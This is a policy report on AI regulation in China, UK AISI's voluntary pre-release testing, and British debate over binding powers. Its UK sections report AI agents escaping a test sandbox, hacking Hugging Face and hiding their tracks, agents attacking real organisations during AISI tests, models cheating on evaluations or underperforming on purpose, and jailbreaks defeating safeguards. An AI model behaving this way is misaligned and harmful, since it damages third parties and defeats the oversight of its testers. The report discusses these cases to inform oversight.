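The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised fines. A company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious. The amendment also added an article on AI, which supports research and calls for risk monitoring.

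Since September 2025, separate rules have added to the 2023 labelling duties by requiring hidden labels in a file's metadata. In February 2026 the CAC acted against accounts spreading false information without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Other agencies have acted under older laws. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported in its September and October issue that Beijing's market regulator had handled its first case of a business using AI to forge images of well-known people for false advertising. The firm described a marked increase in AI enforcement over the following two months.

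In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. The number of products was almost nine times the 1,586 services and applications that had completed a generative AI filing or registration by the end of June.

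Some of those products may have had deep synthesis filings or been exempt from filing, so 14,000 is not a count of companies evading the procedure. Still, the comparison suggests that a great deal of AI in China operates outside the two lists and that regulators rely heavily on campaigns to reach it.

### Notification or licence

In legal form, filing is a notification. Article 23 of the Measures deals with permits separately, which implies that a filing is not a permit. China's Administrative Licensing Law also prevents ministries from creating licences through their own rules, such as the Measures.

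In practice, a company must meet pass marks to get a filing number, and it needs that number before it can launch a public chatbot. Under the 2022 rules, by contrast, a company files its recommendation algorithm after launching the service. MERICS's description of a de facto licensing regime therefore seems right for new chatbots.

Apple's case shows that people in the industry see filing as a form of approval. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published filings for AI services on phones from Apple, Huawei, Samsung and four other makers. Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) called Apple's filing a compliance pass, and Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported it as an approval. Even China Daily, a state newspaper, used "approved" in its headline, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

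Apple's filing originally covered phones. The company completed a further step for tablets and laptops only in November, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The filing requirement slows developers down, mainly at the first launch. A wait of two to five months is long in an industry where a leading model can lose its place within a quarter. Qian found a surge of newly listed applications about three months after the release of R1 in January 2025, and a surge of new models about six months after it, which is consistent with the time the reviews take. Once a model family is on the list, its developer can usually release new versions without a new entry. This makes the procedure easier for developers to tolerate but a weaker check on what they release.

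The assessment costs a small firm almost the same however few users it has. Even a text-only model requires 3,000 test questions and the manual review of at least 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. An established platform can spread this cost across many products. A start-up can avoid much of it by registering an app that uses another company's filed model, and local subsidies may cover the rest. The rapid growth in registrations suggests that many firms find registering manageable, though it leaves them dependent on the larger developers.

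The filing procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing open models. The Measures regulate services to the mainland public and do not mention the publication of model files. A developer that only publishes the files has a good argument that it need not file, while a company that turns them into a public chatbot is clearly covered. This leaves room for research, but the downloaded model does not include a filed chatbot's blocked keywords and other filters, so someone running it abroad has only the safeguards the developer trained into it.

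Censorship is the most serious objection to the filing system. Human Rights in China (2026), a campaign group, argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems. The national standard supports this view, since it requires companies to filter political content out of the training data, test the model's answers for it, and block users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Phones that run a model locally must also have a keyword filter and keep safety logs.

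The standard's limit on refusals keeps chatbots from rejecting every question about China's political system and history. But their answers must still avoid the political risks on the list, so the limit helps users get an answer without protecting dissenting views.

A general AI law could settle the legal dispute, since a national law can create a licence. China has no such general law yet, but its main economic planning agency called for faster work on one in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree.

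## How the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement

UK AISI, a public body, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer still decides whether to release it. In China, a company tests its own chatbot against a national standard, and the regulator then decides whether the chatbot may launch.

### From taskforce to security institute

UK AISI began as a taskforce that the British government set up in April 2023 to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce had an initial £100 million, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Hogarth still chairs.

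The institute had begun its first pre-deployment tests by February 2024 and had taken on 23 new researchers in about four months, according to a UK AISI progress report. It now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to its website. That budget is somewhat more than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

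It is less clear which department the institute now belongs to. On 1 December 2026, the footer of its web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the footer may be out of date because the government reorganised its departments that year. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was issued in October by the Cabinet Office, UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but not by the science department.

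When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, described a "clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025). He is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The institute's work changed little when it was renamed in February 2025. It had tested models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities from the start, and after the renaming it continued to study how chatbots inform voters and how many people turn to AI for emotional support. The clearest addition was work on crime, with publications on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

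### From agreement to published result

A pre-deployment test goes roughly as follows, though the details depend on the developer.

1. The developer agrees to cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere have memoranda of understanding with the British government that include commitments to work with UK AISI. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026. A memorandum of understanding normally states intentions and creates no legal duty.
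2. The developer gives the institute early access, sometimes to an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI reported on the behaviour of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For some tests the safeguards are off, so that the results show what the model could do for someone who had got round them.
3. The institute runs its evaluations, which range from automatically marked questions to long exercises with human experts.
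4. Staff read the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did. A score can mislead: in July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.
5. The institute reports its findings to the developer in private. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards, limit who may use the model or postpone the release. It can also do nothing.
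6. The institute publishes some of the results. A few evaluations appear under the model's name, while others appear only as part of a general trend. The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.

The evaluations fall into four main areas:

| Area | What the institute examines | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Finding weaknesses in code, attacking simulated networks | Automatically marked challenges, simulated networks |
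| Chemistry and biology | Scientific knowledge, laboratory instructions, troubleshooting | Question sets, long written tasks, studies of human users |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Software engineering, AI research, self-copying, deliberate underperformance | Tasks for AI agents, which act over many steps without guidance |
| Safeguards | How much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model | Red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) by experts |

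A failed task doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators usually cap the computing that an agent may use on each task, and UK AISI has found that a higher cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how quickly frontier models appear to improve. A result therefore applies to the budget tested, and an attacker with more money may get further.

### Inspect, the institute's testing software

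UK AISI wrote testing software called Inspect and released it as open source in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the tasks, usually with their correct answers. The solver determines whether the model may tackle them in one reply, over several turns, or with tools such as a web browser. The scorer marks the result, either by comparing it with the correct answer or by having a second model grade it.

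Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find security flaws. The dataset might contain 50 small programs, each hiding a string of text that the model can read only by exploiting a flaw. The solver lets the model run commands in an isolated environment, and the scorer checks whether its answer contains the string. Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester can run the same file with another model's name to get a comparable score.

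The institute has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for isolating AI agents and software for analysing transcripts. Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the users include several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators in the US. They think Inspect could become the industry standard if the British government keeps paying for it. Inspect may be the institute's most lasting influence, since other evaluators can use it even when British testers don't have access to a new model.

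### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the fullest record of the institute's first two years. It draws on research on more than 30 models and focuses on those released between 2022 and October 2025. In most evaluations, testers ran each model on each task ten times. The charts show the best result to date, so they track the frontier and give little information about the average model.

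| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% completed (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts |

The biology questions in the last row are meant to be difficult, and people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on them. If the 60% is a relative increase over that score, the best model got about 61% right (38% × 1.6).

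The report also measures the length of cyber security tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. That length was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025. The institute estimated that it doubled at least every eight months. In May 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

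Some of the biology results come from studies of people. Non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory instructions for a virology task had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group using models did.

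That is a large effect, but a feasible protocol does not guarantee a successful experiment, and the institute checked only selected protocols in a laboratory. Models also struggled to complete all the steps of one biological design task.

The expert effort needed to get round safeguards against certain malicious requests rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. But the testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried.

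The 60% success rate on self-replication came from simplified tasks, and the institute had no evidence at the time that models tried to copy themselves unprompted. Some models could also underperform on purpose when told to. This would be a serious problem for any testing body if models began to do it on their own.

The report acknowledges that it may underestimate what the models can do and that it does not compare named models or developers. It shows that safeguards vary a good deal, but readers cannot tell which developers have weak ones.

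### Zero Energy and the other evaluations of 2026

In 2026 UK AISI published a series of evaluations of named models, mostly on cyber security. The most demanding used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI agent to attack. The institute had started with public capture-the-flag challenges, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A range has several operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools.

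In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then urged organisations to attend to "cybersecurity basics" and consider using AI for defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's full attack simulations. The institute took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

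UK AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers planted no weaknesses, so an agent has to find an unintended one.

Two models have solved the Zero Energy cyber range, UK AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026, for both models). The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest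 cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

The model's true success rate could be below 100% even though it succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a true rate of 78% would do so about one time in twenty. But even 78% would be alarming against a network like this, and the older model's complete failure suggests that the range was a real obstacle until very recently. Zero Energy already has little room left to measure progress, because it can't distinguish between two models that both solve it every time.

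The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from them. All three came from OpenAI, and the institute has not yet reported how other developers' models perform. The test also simulated only one network. The NCSC nevertheless treated the result as a reason to act, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

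The public learned of the result roughly two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which is late for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model or how to defend against it.

The institute also tested what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a study of open protein models, which found that removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard, but that further training by a user might undo it.

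The institute needs no agreement to test models that are already public. It and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined a new Chinese model within days of its release and found it behind the leading closed American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Another UK AISI study that July found recent open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

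### When the institute's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. A week later, its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents working on a cyber challenge had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%).

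The test conditions contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards, but had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. An earlier warning sign came in April, when an agent inside one of the institute's closed test environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

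UK AISI declared an incident and ended the tests. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing. On 1 October, the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It deserves credit for finding the problem and publishing it within a week. But because it asks companies for their most capable models with the safeguards off, it has to be at least as secure as the companies, and in July it was not secure enough to contain the models.

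### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

The institute's work on safeguards provides the best evidence that its tests change anything. In 2025 its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Beaumont writes that this kind of collaboration drove "concrete mitigations". He doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed, and he is describing his own organisation's work.

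By July 2026 the institute had also begun testing safeguards that frontier companies use internally. One of its teams was trying to defeat the companies' monitors, and it published early lessons from the work.

There is much less evidence that testing has altered releases. Beaumont's list of ten achievements for 2025 includes no release that a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a test. Developers may prefer to keep such decisions quiet, and they often have several reasons for them.

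Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell whether UK AISI's testing affects a company's release decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let selected technology companies use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic announced this decision before UK AISI published its evaluation, so the published result can't have caused it. The institute's private findings might have contributed, but outsiders have no way to know.

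### Late and refused access

The agreements worked fairly well until September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI early access while allowing similar American organisations to test the model. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

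The White House's request to withhold new models came later that month and affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a senior US official who said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. By then the three September models had been public for almost three weeks, so the 17-day delay probably meant that any full test of them took place after release instead of before deployment.

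### Criticism and the institute's reply

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British AI testing industry, set requirements for the firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and lead research on subjects such as verification (checking developers' claims about their systems). They also warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks.

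The institute argues that working by agreement gets it more than a copy of the model, because close collaboration gives it "privileged access" to developers' methods and lets it support their decisions on safety. This argument has some merit, since a company can comply with a legal demand and still volunteer nothing. But events in September showed that a foreign government can suspend the arrangement with a request. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, though that instruction is not binding without legislation.

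The institute is also close to the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It publishes joint research with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Beaumont responds that developers keep coming back because the evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". That is weak reassurance, since companies would also return to a lenient tester. The institute's publications are a better defence. In 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors, and it disclosed what Mythos 5 had done to real people, although it depends on both models' developers for access.

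The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which justifies keeping its biology questions and the methods that defeated a safeguard secret. But preventing misuse is a poor reason to withhold when the institute got access to each model and whether the developer fixed the faults before release, because this information would not help an attacker. It would also show how well testing by agreement works.

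## The British debate over legal powers over AI developers

No British law requires a frontier AI developer to submit a model for testing, report a dangerous failure or delay a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. By then two parliamentary committees had called for legislation, and the Prime Minister had warned that AI might advance beyond human control.

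### From existing regulators to a promised bill

The policy of leaving AI to existing regulators dates from a March 2023 white paper (a government policy document). The Conservative government of the time wanted each regulator to apply shared principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, in its own field. The financial regulator would deal with AI in lending, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. A general-purpose model can be used in both, but no regulator was responsible for the model itself.

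MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reviewed the policy in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024). Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, supported working through existing regulators but wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if any of them lacked the necessary powers. The committee was also worried by press reports that some developers had not given the then-new safety institute the early access they had promised at Bletchley.

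Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained a similar commitment that July. In November a House of Lords committee's call for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models came up for debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The committee also warned against rules that would limit open-source development or shut out smaller companies.

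The government did not introduce the bill, and a witness complained in oral evidence to the UK Parliament that it had reportedly delayed even the consultation. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October (Rough, 2026), confirmed that the government had still not introduced legislation.

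Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced the AI (Regulation) Bill in 2023 as a private member's bill. According to *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), it would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to society as a whole. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and this one has not become law.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety without a new bill. These powers mainly concern harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used them by October, according to Rough.

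In June 2026 Holmes opened a Lords debate by criticising the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary" approach, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended the 2023 policy and opposed a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that tracks debates. Another peer said ministers were legislating on cyber security but hesitating over AI safety. The peer thought they feared damaging growth, and believed European regulation had done so.

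### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped OpenAI's test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and took steps to hide their activity. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

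Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what rules required companies to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements".

Later that month Narayan answered similar questions from the Commons business committee. In his letter, he wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), without promising a bill or ruling one out.

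The government responded by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", a service to handle incidents that AI agents cause. The service might limit the damage from the next attack, but it gives the state no say over how developers contain their agents.

Earlier access for British testers might not have prevented the attack either. UK AISI mostly tests models that a developer is preparing to release, whereas these agents escaped during the developer's own evaluation. The incident is therefore a better argument for rules on containment and reporting than for compulsory testing before release. In an accident that same month, agents in UK AISI's own cyber tests acted against real organisations, which suggests that government testers would need to follow the same containment rules.

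### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by UK AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

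Five weeks later the committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British oversight and makes recommendations on each, which the government does not have to accept. Closing the gaps would change the present arrangements as follows.

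1. Acceptable risk. Britain has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable or how much risk is too much. If UK AISI finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, no threshold determines whether the developer should hold it back. A definition would give testers and ministers a standard for judging the result.
2. Access to models. UK AISI has to ask for early access. With a statutory power, a public body could demand it, and a company that refused would be breaking the law.
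3. Independent verification. The state cannot insist that outsiders check what developers claim about their own safety measures. Verification would make those claims harder to exaggerate.
4. Internal use, training and containment. Developers run powerful models inside their companies before the public can use them. Enforceable controls would apply during this period, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.
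5. Evidence before release. At present, testers have to find a danger and persuade the developer to act on it. A duty to produce safety evidence would shift the burden to the developer.
6. Incident reporting. Developers have no general duty to tell the government when an agent escapes or attacks someone. Mandatory reports would help officials warn other potential victims and spot failures that several companies share.
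7. Power to stop. The final decision on release belongs to the developer. A power to restrict or halt deployment would give that decision to the state in the most serious cases, which makes it the largest change of the ten.
8. Irreversible release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Stronger safeguards would have to apply before publication.
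9. Liability and redress. A victim may struggle to establish whether the developer, the company that built a product on the model or the user is responsible. Clearer liability would make compensation easier to get and give developers a financial reason to take care.
10. Whistleblowers. Employees may know about a danger long before outside testers do. Better legal protection would let them report it at less risk to their careers.

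Several of these measures depend on one another. If a regulator could stop a release but had no definition of acceptable risk, its decisions would look arbitrary and companies would probably challenge them in court. Guaranteed access to a model would, on its own, give the state better information but would not let it stop the release.

The committee does not think that one law could deal with all of this. It proposes five approaches that would work together:

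- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights that give people protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The general duty would matter most for unforeseen dangers, since Parliament can't write specific rules for them in advance. But the duty is vague, so developers would need guidance on how much prevention is enough, which again depends on defining acceptable risk. The committee wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together, and it wants regulation to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

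### The government's response in October and November

The government's announcements that autumn focused on security. In October the Cabinet Office, UK AISI and the NCSC, among others, announced stronger national defences against AI risks. Narayan promised that month to legislate where necessary, but no bill has followed yet.

On 29 November Henry de Zoete, now UK AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In it they said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually produce stronger successors without human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

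They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

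*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them telling Burnham that no known method makes a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This shows how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but it measures cost and is little evidence of how much research the agents completed.

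The letter strengthens the case for law because, if developers cannot reliably control more capable models, it is harder to justify leaving release decisions to them. But it also complicates that case because, according to the institute, nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. A regulator that demanded proof would in practice have to accept weaker evidence or refuse some models altogether.

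Burnham read from the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He set out four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
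- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI for good: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham suggested to the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would be a considerable change from now, when UK AISI mostly depends on the models and information developers choose to share.

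Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's coming meeting in Miami. He conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so UK AISI will share the money with much larger services.

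A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the subject more urgent. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was still under way. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could be due to victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but it is too large to dismiss.

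### What binds developers and what only asks them

The guardrails closely resemble some of the committee's recommendations, but so far they are only requests. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with UK AISI | In use | Voluntary |
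| Four guardrails | Announced on 30 November | A request |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None yet |
| AI safety powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Enacted, but unused as of October | None until ministers make regulations |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet passed | Would bind some infrastructure they own or use |
| Government bill on frontier AI | Promised in 2024, not introduced | None |

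The cyber security bill comes closest to creating a new legal duty for AI developers. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as energy and health, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so a developer with a British data centre could have to report an attack on it. The bill would not give the government power over whether the developer may release a model.

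Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether the AI companies would accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. However, a company can support regulation in general and still resist a particular demand for access.

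### Guaranteed access and the risk to cooperation

In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models, and UK AISI had no power to insist on testing them. This is the main evidence for giving the institute a legal right of access.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had already called in July for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The group praised UK AISI's technical skill but found AISI's work too loosely connected to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

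If the law compelled companies to cooperate, they might hand over only what it required, and the institute could lose some of what it now gets by agreement, such as unfinished models and versions without safeguards.

The state could avoid much of this by using the power only after a company refuses. Similarly, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes that the law enforce promises companies have already made to test models before deployment and to tell governments how they manage risks. Companies would find it awkward to argue against duties they have publicly accepted.

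Even a reserve power might have failed in September, though. The developers would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a request from the US government to withhold the models, and an American company would have had strong reasons to put its own government first.

### National law and foreign developers

The business committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could still attach conditions to services offered in the country, as China does with foreign chatbots. These conditions would work reasonably well with companies that want British customers and have staff or assets in the UK.

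Blocking a model from sale in Britain would do much less against cyberattacks. A criminal abroad can use the model to attack a British hospital even if it is not sold there. Blocking it could even leave British defenders without a tool that attackers have. Open models are even harder to control, because a British regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights on a foreign website.

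Ritchie nevertheless thinks that regulating models would give Britain more international influence. A British law might set an example for other countries or help carry out a future treaty. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention for the same reason. On its own, a national law would probably do more to establish who is responsible for a model in Britain than to prevent a dangerous one from being released elsewhere.

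### A regulator or a research body

If Parliament creates new powers, it will have to decide who holds them. UK AISI has the technical staff, but giving it the power to punish companies could make them more guarded with its researchers. A separate regulator would avoid that problem, but it would need the institute's results and enough expertise to understand them. The business committee stresses that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which answers to Parliament.

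Concern about the industry's influence is another reason to give a regulator some independence from the companies. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while working for Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

Supporters of a regulator disagree about how much it should cover. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single regulator to cover the whole AI supply chain, partly so that people know when AI is involved in decisions about them, whereas Labour's promise covered only a handful of developers. A broad law would protect people from ordinary harms, such as an unfair hiring decision, but it would take longer to write and affect far more businesses.

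The effect on growth depends largely on this choice. The business committee argues that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth. Those estimates do not measure whether regulation would help or hinder that contribution. A law limited to the largest developers would spare most start-ups the cost of compliance, but start-ups that build on open models could still suffer if stricter safeguards discouraged developers from releasing those models.

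## Japan's AI law without penalties and its AI Safety Institute

Japan has had a general AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, since 2025, but companies pay no fine for ignoring it. The law's main purpose is to get the country to build and use more AI. Officials can investigate problems and give advice, and most of the detail is in voluntary guidance. In late November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add penalties, aimed mainly at the most capable AI services.

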